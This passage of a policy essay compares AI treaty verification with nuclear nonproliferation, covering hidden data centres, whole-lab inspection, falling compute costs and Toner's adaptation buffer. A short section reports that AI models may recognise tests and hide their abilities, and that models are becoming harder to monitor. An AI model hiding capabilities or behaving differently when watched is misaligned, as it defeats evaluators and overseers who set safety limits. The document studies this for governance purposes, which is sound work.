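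Where training is allowed, the operator would declare each job and inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether they got the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) extends the idea to a whole data centre. A device on the data centre's external network connection would turn all the traffic into short, time-stamped digital fingerprints, which do not reveal the contents. Later, the operator would have to show that the declared jobs account for exactly that traffic. This would check only declared chips and could not find chips in another building.

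Operators might also disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares this to the tricks people use to get past chatbots' safety filters. It adds that a cheat with a small secret data centre would want to do some of the work on large monitored clusters, because most of the computing power is there. Checks on declared chips could therefore expose a project that began in a secret data centre.

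The nearest nuclear equivalent of a data centre is an enrichment plant, where inspectors check how far the operator is enriching the uranium. This is easier because uranium leaves traces. IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at all three suspected sites they sampled in Iran, which Iran struggled to explain (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). But a chip that trained a banned model last month looks like any other chip, so an inspector may find nothing unless somebody recorded the work at the time. Monitoring therefore has to be continuous. If the available methods are not good enough for a site, the draft requires its owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors then check that they stay off.

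### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification will fail first in the search for hidden sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, although the computers would fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd from above. A site with 1,000 H100s, however, can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

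Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws power at a steady rate day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills.

The 10,000-chip figure relies on a single analysis, in which a program examined satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites, but the owners in that sample were not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if owners deliberately concealed their sites, nobody could rule out a secret one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

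How much this matters depends on the threshold. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10^25, and Aguirre would set it at 10^27, as would Miotti and colleagues. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100s in the hidden cluster | What could give it away | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
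|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost nothing visible from outside | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers, unless the owner conceals them | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Large buildings and a very large power supply | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

With a limit of 10^27 operations, the sites that satellites miss are too small to matter for years, but with a limit of 10^24, a site just small enough to escape notice could finish a banned run in a few days. Miotti and colleagues also prohibit clusters that can perform more than 10^19 operations a second. That is about 10,000 H100s at full speed, which is close to the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably see. Their limits are much easier to police than MIRI's, but they would permit models trained with up to a thousand times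 as much computing, and nobody knows whether those would be safe.

MIRI's draft treaty would use domestic police and tax authorities as well as satellites to find chips, starting with the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues expect every cluster above 10,000 H100s to be monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years to find the smallest, although the treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for all of them.

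If one country suspects another of hiding a site, it can request a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection. The suspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. But the executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. IAEA special inspections have a similar weakness because they need the state's permission. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide are large enough to power 100 H100s.

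Much would therefore depend on spies and informants. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, which IAEA safeguards do not. People working on a secret AI project may fear what they are building, and Scher and colleagues hope some would come forward.

### Whether AI could be as verifiable as nuclear weapons

Baker is more optimistic, but he considers only training on large numbers of specialised chips and assumes that the chips would have built-in features to help inspectors, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity. For each main obstacle, he asks whether a nuclear agreement overcame one at least as great.

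Secrecy is the first obstacle. If engineers can develop ways to check a chip without exposing the owner's data, the remaining worry is that foreign inspectors will be physically close to secrets, a risk that nuclear states came to accept. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspection, or less. He also expects resistance because there is no precedent, so he advises starting with a weak system that governments can strengthen quickly. Nuclear inspectors likewise began with research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

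The nuclear record gives Baker some support. He finds no known major failure in the strongest version of any of the three kinds of system he studied, which cover nonproliferation, arms limits and test bans. The older IAEA safeguards did much worse, missing secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria and smaller efforts elsewhere. Even so, all the weapons programmes they missed came to light or ended before they produced a bomb.

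AI inspectors would have less time to find a secret programme than nuclear inspectors do. A secret nuclear programme takes years, so inspectors can miss it for a long time and still find it early enough. Several years after Israel bombed a building in Syria, the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a reactor. If AI inspectors took that long to find a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, they would be far too late to stop a training run that takes three days.

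Baker's first condition is also still unmet. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on built-in chip mechanisms that could resist a capable government, and they thought it was reasonable to estimate two to five more years of work. Their draft therefore begins with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips.

### Inspecting the whole company

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026), Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They think governments need not wait for better chips to do this. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres and question employees. They could also read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything.

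AI companies already do much of the necessary monitoring. According to Choussat and Khoja, most record employees' screens and keystrokes, and log experiments to track how staff use company chips. Inspectors would need permission to read these records, and could use AI systems to search them for possible violations.

This would let governments enforce rules that they could not enforce by counting chips. Inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most computing power to check whether AI systems are designing their own successors. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or see which abilities a company is trying to improve in the later stages of training. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would audit the chip manufacturers, compare total production with the number of chips at declared sites, and check satellite images and electricity use. Like MIRI's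 proposal, theirs is therefore weak at detecting small undeclared sites.

One objection is that inspection would open every American trade secret to Chinese inspectors, and every Chinese one to Americans. Choussat and Khoja reply that a determined government can steal most of them anyway. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. Spies can bribe or threaten staff, and hackers have many ways in. If one country raced ahead, its methods would soon leak to its rival, so Choussat and Khoja think open inspection would change little.

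This reply is partly right, but inspection could reveal more than theft does. Stealing is slow and incomplete, and the thief may get caught. An inspector with permission to read everything would learn what a company knows as soon as the company knew it, including which experiments had failed. The reply also holds only while security stays poor. If companies achieve the protection against theft that Christiano wants, whole-lab inspection would give away what they had protected.

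Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases. But those inspectors were allowed to see very little. According to Baker, the host country covered the parts of the missiles that held the warheads, so that visitors could count the warheads without learning their design. IAEA inspectors are also restricted. Host countries examine their equipment and escort them throughout their visits, and the agency has reported no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. Whole-lab inspection would give inspectors much more access, closer to letting Soviet officials read the files at Los Alamos.

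Inspection could also help a country that cheats. If China or the United States had a secret cluster, it would learn from its inspectors' reports on the other country's laboratories how to make the best use of those chips. Choussat and Khoja's answer is most convincing if both governments are so frightened of the technology that neither cares much about being ahead. A government that wanted to be able to resume the race would have good reason to refuse.

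Inspectors could start work without any new invention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today, though it needs a lot of staff. But it cites Brundage and colleagues, who describe four levels of AI auditing and call the most demanding one "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes surprise visits, tests that destroy sample chips, and continuous monitoring for active deception. Ordinary inspection might catch a careless company, but a government that had prepared for the visit would be much harder to catch.

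### Doubts about an IAEA for AI

Several critics in Hatz's review doubt that a body like the IAEA would suit AI at all. Some, including Klyman and Piliero, object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. For an inspectorate, the difficulty is largely the number of sites. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. An AI agency that enforced a 16-chip limit might have to consider many thousands of data centres, most of them doing ordinary business. MIRI's draft would reduce the number by moving chips into fewer buildings, at some expense to the chips' owners.

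Another critic, Stewart, argues that AI is digital and hard to detect. This is true of code and model weights but much less true of a large data centre, so the strength of the objection again depends on how small a cluster inspectors have to find.

The objection that private companies lead AI development seems weaker, because governments already station inspectors in private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector on the premises. Companies would object more to inspectors from a rival country. Negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced a similar fear that inspection would put countries without the bomb at a commercial disadvantage. According to Baker, nuclear-weapon states helped ease this fear by volunteering their own civilian plants for inspection.

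MIRI's draft departs from the IAEA model by requiring the technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China, each of which would also run its own verification effort. This arrangement resembles the American-Soviet arms treaties, in which neither side had to trust an international agency's judgement.

### The inspectors already inside

No government today inspects AI companies on behalf of another government, but two companies have recently given outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

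OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI systems. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Both arrangements are voluntary, with no treaty behind them. The companies chose their assessors, whereas banks do not choose their examiners. No assessor is responsible for reassuring the Chinese government, and none could demand entry to a site that the company had not mentioned. Still, Baker thinks a strong system begins roughly this way. A company that has already settled what an outsider may read, and who decides on redactions, has answered some of the questions that a treaty would raise.

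### Models that recognise tests

Embedded assessors also face the problem that an AI model, unlike uranium, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Developers typically monitor an AI system by having another one read its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans them. Whole-lab inspectors would probably have to do the same, because no human team could read all of a company's logs.

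Chip counts avoid this problem, since a model's behaviour during a test does not change the number of chips in the building. But the problem can still affect how the limits are set. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and use the results to decide whether the thresholds are still low enough. If a model hid what it could do, inspectors might perfectly enforce a limit that was too high.

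## General usefulness and the demand for AI

Even if inspectors could find every chip, governments would still have to decide what to forbid, and many critics think the nuclear comparison fails here. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use, while AI has none. Horowitz and Kahn object in an AI Frontiers commentary that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. The objection is partly technical, since it may be impossible to separate harmful AI from useful AI, and partly political, since hardly anyone wants to go without AI.

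### Where the nuclear regime draws its line

Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology overlap more than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, but Japan built the Rokkasho plant to recycle fuel for power stations. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to 4 per cent for a reactor can also enrich it further for a bomb.

Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for weapons. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. By the standard formula, turning natural uranium into one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium-235, a typical level for weapons, takes about 193 units if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Starting from 4 per cent fuel takes only about 65 units, and starting from 20 per cent takes about 18. About two-thirds of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 4 per cent, and about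 nine-tenths by 20 per cent.

There is no natural boundary between a peaceful plant and a military one, so the nonproliferation regime defines one by enrichment level, quantity and declared purpose, all of which inspectors can check. The United States asks more of its own partners. According to Klyman and Piliero, it seeks nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries under which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium.

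The 20 per cent enrichment limit has been useful partly because instruments can measure enrichment and partly because it barely restricts honest users. Ordinary reactor fuel is enriched far below 20 per cent, so a country that stays under the limit gives up almost no electricity.

### Looking for a similar line in AI

In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) examines whether one state could tell if another's AI was civilian or military. The paper rates each part of an AI system by its "distinguishability", or how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart.

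| What the outsider examines | Hickey's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low | Developers keep the details secret, and model files are small and easy to move |
| Training data | Low | Most of it is general, though data for later, specialised training reveals more |
| Computing power | Low to medium | Large purchases are traceable, but the same chips can simulate the climate or a war |
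| Software around the model | Medium | A program that plans deliveries for a shop can also plan an army's supplies |
| Physical equipment | High | Weapons have specialised parts, and observers can watch armies test and deploy them |

Hickey expects the distinction to become harder to draw as models become more general. He gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but not long-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy it, because it would do little against Russia's missiles and was plainly a defence against Iran. A more general AI model that could predict the path of a medium-range missile might also predict the path of a long-range one, so it would reassure Russia less. The interceptors would still have to change, which is why Hickey rates physical equipment so highly.

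He therefore prefers limits on weapons to limits on models. His precedent is the 1987 treaty that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly suggests regulating what outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size and weight, or restricting computing infrastructure.

Limits on weapons make sense for armed drones but would do little against an autonomous successor, which would be just as dangerous if a bank had built it instead of a military. Robichaud's *Asterisk* essay points out that AI safety experts worry as much about misaligned civilian systems as about military ones. Hatz reads Hickey's work more broadly, as a search for ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. One of Hickey's suggestions does fit that description: states could prohibit models with particular high-risk abilities, such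 as copying themselves.

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities directly, but since nobody can confidently predict them before training, they chose to limit the size of the training run instead. Training size resembles enrichment level in that both are continuous scales on which governments can set a limit without first sorting good uses from bad ones. But a limit on training size could deprive honest users of much more than a 20 per cent limit on enrichment does.

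### How widely people use each technology

Horowitz and Kahn put nuclear power at less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. AI has spread much further in a few years. Klyman and Piliero note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release in late 2022, and more than a billion people now use AI. Hickey cites research estimating that applications built on large AI models could help with around half of the tasks in the economy, though this does not measure how much businesses already use AI. Most AI builders are businesses. Klyman and Piliero cite a count for 2023 in which companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

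These figures show how much people would object to losing AI, but they don't show that its inputs are impossible to control. Millions of people use nuclear electricity without handling uranium, and most ChatGPT users never handle an AI chip or model weights. A government can regulate a few large plants even if the whole population uses what they produce.

AI's general usefulness makes inspection harder. Nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, so a foreign inspector learns little there about a country's banks or its army. A single data centre, however, may serve a hospital, a bank and a defence contractor. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating without learning unrelated secrets. This is hardest where permitted and prohibited activities share a facility, according to a War on the Rocks article on AI verification.

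### Why most states never built the bomb

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that "so far no country has resisted the temptation" to build nuclear weapons once it could. Three years later, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build them by the 1970s. He had seen a secret forecast that eight more countries would acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually did, although India and South Africa took longer than predicted. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did, though they had the engineers to build one.

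Drawing on decades of work by historians and social scientists, Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it, an explanation he admits is simplified. Even countries as poor as North Korea and Pakistan could acquire the technology. But he writes that nuclear weapons have little value as military assets or political tools for the vast majority of members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

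Policy helped keep that demand low. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Export controls made a bomb harder to build, and the threat of sanctions discouraged countries from trying. The horror of Hiroshima contributed to a taboo against using the bomb, and later to a norm against acquiring it. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from their region, which assured each country that its neighbours were not building any.

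The regime was much less effective against governments determined to have a bomb. By Robichaud's account, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired one after 1974. Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and Syria failed, and Iran was caught running another. Three of these seven governments got a bomb, which is a far worse record for the regime than nine nuclear states among more than 190 countries. The count is a little unfair to the regime because it omits places such as South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up under American pressure. But it also credits the regime with the failures in Iraq and Syria, which were partly due to Israeli air strikes on their reactors.

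The nuclear record is weak evidence about AI because almost every government and large company wants AI. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a former leader of Pakistan, said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if that was what it took to get a bomb. Nobody knows whether the nonproliferation regime would have survived if a hundred governments had been as determined as he was. A report by the think tank CNAS (2022) summarises research by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who found that countries tend to resist banning a weapon that has already proved useful.

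But wanting AI is different from wanting an autonomous successor. A government that expected superintelligence to escape its control would have even less reason to want it than Australia has to want a nuclear warhead. However, Horowitz and Kahn point out that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position at once, whereas AI becomes more valuable with each improvement. Unlike a half-built bomb, which is worth very little, an AI model halfway to superintelligence could be the best product on the market. So companies and governments could come very close to building a successor without ever having wanted one.

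### Leaving existing uses alone

Scher and colleagues try to separate the AI people already use from AI that nobody has built yet. Their draft agreement caps the size of training runs but lets people keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained only 50 to 100 models above the draft's limit, so the ban would directly affect few developers. The draft's exceptions for work such as medicine and self-driving cars could allow some runs above that limit. Crootof's research offers some support for this approach, since it suggests that bans work better when they are narrow and clear about what is allowed.

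The draft does more to meet demand for today's AI than for future AI. An ordinary power station gains nothing from weapons-grade fuel, but a hospital or software company might gain a lot from next year's model. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Horowitz and Kahn suggest, however, that open models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business purposes. They see this as a reason chip controls would fail, but if they are right, most businesses could also tolerate a cap.

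Exceptions for medicine are harder to write than exceptions for cars. A model that can only drive has limited potential for misuse, but a medical model may contain a lot of information about what harms the body. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a drug-discovery model suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. Somebody would still have had to make the substances. The model was also specialised, so an exception limited to narrow systems would still have covered it.

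The American executive order of 2023 treated biology as a reason for more caution. Hickey notes that it set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for general models. MIRI's draft could give medical projects more freedom than others, so the technical body would have to examine each of them for possible misuse. If the best medical assistant turned out to be a general frontier model, an exception for it would permit the training that the agreement is supposed to prevent.

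The plan also assumes that existing models are safe to run. Writing in November 2025, Scher and colleagues would extend controls to the use of any model that was dangerous to run or could do much of the work of AI development. Since then, the leading companies have used their models for a growing share of their research, so an agreement signed now might already have to restrict some existing uses.

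### Trading access for restraint

American security guarantees gave allies much of what they wanted from a bomb, so they had less need to build one. Access to AI might work similarly. Hickey suggests that American companies could supply allies with civilian and military AI, which would give those allies less reason to develop large models of their own.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) turns this idea into a bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. Members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer countries. They would also keep chips and high-risk models from non-members that might undercut the rules. The benefits could include subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, or cash. A member that broke the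 rules would risk expulsion and the loss of hardware and software.

Atoms for Peace is a mixed precedent. It laid the foundation for the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology. But Robichaud writes that the trade it encouraged also helped countries develop enrichment and reprocessing plants that could make bomb fuel. India's 1974 nuclear test was one result. O'Keefe recognises the same danger for AI, since a country could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

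A supplier can share AI more safely than reactor technology, because it can keep the chips and the model at home and let other countries use them over a network. If a country breaks the rules, the supplier can close its account, whereas nobody could take back what India had learned about separating plutonium.

Remote access also helps when the same frontier model could be used for both medicine and an attack. The supplier can refuse dangerous requests and look for suspicious patterns of use. Hickey suggests giving vetted researchers access to versions with greater potential for misuse, while the public gets safer ones. These measures separate permitted from forbidden uses by looking at the user and the request, which the nuclear regime rarely has to do. They are useful against terrorists but would not stop a successor, which could be dangerous without any malicious user.

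Many governments may not want AI on those terms, since a supplier could cut off the AI their hospitals and offices use over an unrelated trade dispute. O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's benefit-sharing has fallen short of its promises, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. Giving countries their own chips would make the bargain more attractive but also easier to leave.

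O'Keefe concedes that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does. This affects how much countries give up in the bargain. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up a weapon they had little use for and gained access to a different technology, nuclear power. Under Chips for Peace, a country would accept limits on developing frontier AI in return for access to AI. That is a good deal for a country with no prospect of building a frontier model, because it gives up almost nothing. It is much less attractive to China, which already builds advanced models and is developing its own chip industry.

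## Falling costs and how much time restriction buys

A limit on the size of training runs gets weaker every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. The pace of these improvements largely determines how long controls on chips can delay a dangerous ability.

### Why the same ability takes less computing

Better algorithms are one reason. Most language models now use the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that learns more from each operation than the designs it replaced. Training data has also improved. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web text, but now they clean it, choose the mixture carefully and add material, some of it from stronger models, for the tasks they want a model to do. DistilBERT, an early small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's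 capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Someone had to train the larger model first, so this kind of saving helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead.

Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation but not the number of operations needed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar has bought about 49 per cent more chip performance each year since 2023. At that rate, computing power equal to 16 H100s, the amount MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored, would fall in price from about $500,000 in 2025 to about $100,000 in 2029.

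The usual estimate used to be that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, based on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that looked at models from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold, but its results range from no fall to 50-fold. Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), drew a line through the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and got between 16-fold and 60-fold. Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, now guesses about tenfold and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study.

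The ranges are so wide because researchers have little data. One method tracks how the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time. There are only a few models at each level, so a single release can distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that rate would be an improvement of more than 200 million-fold. The other method fits a statistical model to many releases, and the result depends on the model's assumptions. One of Ho's studies assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

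Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks the training compute needed to reach a given capability probably falls severalfold each year, and individual cases support him. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did years earlier but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that training efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

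Small developers may not get all of this gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer with an older design and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The Transformer needed about 6 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements behave like this, someone with 16 chips would gain less than the headline rates suggest. But the largest of these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit, so the pattern may not hold for runs at the scale governments care about.

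### From 960 chips to 12

About 960 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. If the compute needed to match the resulting model falls threefold a year, 320 chips would be enough after one year, 107 after two and 12 after four. MIRI's draft would leave up to 16 chips unmonitored, so a builder with 12 would not have to declare any hardware. At the newer rates, the number of chips needed would fall below that limit much sooner.

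| Yearly fall in required compute | H100s needed after one year | After two years | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 320 | 107 | 3.7 years |
| 6-fold | 160 | 27 | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | 96 | 10 | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | 16 | Fewer than 1 | 1 year |

A builder willing to spend a year on training could do it with 16 H100s sooner. Today, 80 H100s can do the original run in a year, so 16 would be enough after about 18 months at the threefold rate or 8 months at the tenfold rate. Matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP takes 96,000 H100s for a month today. The number of H100s needed would fall to 16 after about eight years at the threefold rate, or just under four at the tenfold rate.

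The same arithmetic gives the time that any restriction on chips buys:

t = ln(g) / ln(r)

If the compute needed to build a given AI system falls threefold each year, controls that leave a terrorist group with a hundredth of the chips it needs delay it by 4.2 years. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, the delay is two years. Halving the number of chips the group can get adds less than eight months in the first case and less than four in the second. If the group's money also buys 49 per cent more computing each year, the 4.2-year delay shrinks to about three years.

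Supporters of thresholds know that costs are falling. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act without the full approval of Parliament. They would base the new number on tests of models' abilities. MIRI set its own limit low partly because it expected an agreement to take a year or two to come into force.

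But lowering the limit on training works only if inspectors can find the chips. Once 12 chips are enough, governments would have to monitor clusters smaller than 16, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. A reader of MIRI's explanation raised the extreme case in which 10^20 FLOP is enough for a superintelligence, an amount of computation that one H100 can perform in about three days.

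### Longer thinking and scattered training

A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, or by having it answer many times and keeping the best result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that limits on training do not cover these methods at all. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests.

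This doesn't always favour the person with few chips. If a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time, its user may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. Barnett makes this point for MIRI in *The Closing Window* (2026). But this protection is temporary, because models also get cheaper to run. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues took the fall in prices of open-weight models, where competition is strongest, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that this left a gain of about threefold a year from better methods. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while chip capacity grew 2.6-fold.

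Training across many sites is a more direct way around a limit on cluster size. After two years at the threefold rate, seven groups of 16 chips could do in a month what 960 chips can do in a month today, provided that the slow connections between the groups did not delay training. Barnett suggests that governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, shrink the permitted size further, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. A capable cheat might disguise the traffic. All of these measures except the memory cap also make the regime noticeably more intrusive.

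### Cheaper bombs

Officials once worried about falling nuclear costs too. In the secret forecast behind President Kennedy's 1963 warning, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that the cost of nuclear weapons "may come down by a factor of two to five times" and that many more countries could then build them. According to Robichaud's *Asterisk* essay, an overwhelming majority of the studies written between 1949 and 1964 concluded that further spread was inevitable. McNamara was looking about ten years ahead, whereas on the estimates above, the compute needed for a given AI ability can fall by a factor of two to five in one year.

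Enrichment became cheaper with centrifuges, which use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of the older gaseous diffusion plants. A centrifuge plant can also be small enough to hide, and Khan's network sold this technology. But centrifuges did not change the amount of highly enriched uranium in a bomb, or the number of separative work units needed to produce a kilogram of it. A better centrifuge is therefore like a cheaper chip, which lowers the cost of each computation but not the number of computations needed to train a model. A better training algorithm reduces that number, and the nuclear regime never had to cope with an equivalent improvement.

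The forecasts based on cost were wrong largely because most governments decided against a bomb, whereas almost every government wants AI.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner imagines a world in which engineers need less and less uranium to build a bomb. At first, governments could track large stocks and watch enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks controls meant to keep AI from terrorists would likewise have to cover more and more people.

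Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the case for worry. She agrees that advanced AI could help attackers release a new pathogen or shut down a power grid, that some people will try, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she rejects the plan to deny attackers access indefinitely, which she takes Hendrycks and colleagues to be proposing.

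She distinguishes between the frontier and a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models at any given time require more and more chips, so export controls can limit who builds them. A particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making smallpox in a garage, gets cheaper once somebody achieves it. An ability that first required one of the world's best computing clusters often requires only a good gaming laptop a couple of years later.

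*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which extra computing brings diminishing returns, so the largest developers' lead shrinks over time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that the lead may take a long time to shrink, and that the spread of powerful models could be protective if safety depends on how many well-behaved systems help with defense. The spread would be dangerous if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

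Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could teach the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, build the newest models' skills into defensive software, and plan for recovery after a large cyberattack. Against pathogens, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.

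Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a new ability, and researchers can lengthen it by spotting the ability coming earlier. Toner supports both, so she isn't against all nonproliferation. She also admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Even two years is not long to replace the software in every hospital. She excludes AI takeover from her argument because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

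### What happens when the chokepoint fails

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published a more hostile version of the argument in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but he was much more worried about its dangers because models develop abilities that even their makers don't foresee. He thought this could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

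Kapoor and Narayanan think such measures are brittle because nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. They accept that countries found it hard to get around the need for enriched uranium, but argue that AI has no physical equivalent and that rivals can match the best models within months. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the whole regime. They expect the regime to fail eventually, and think the damage will be greater because a society that had relied on it would not have prepared anything else.

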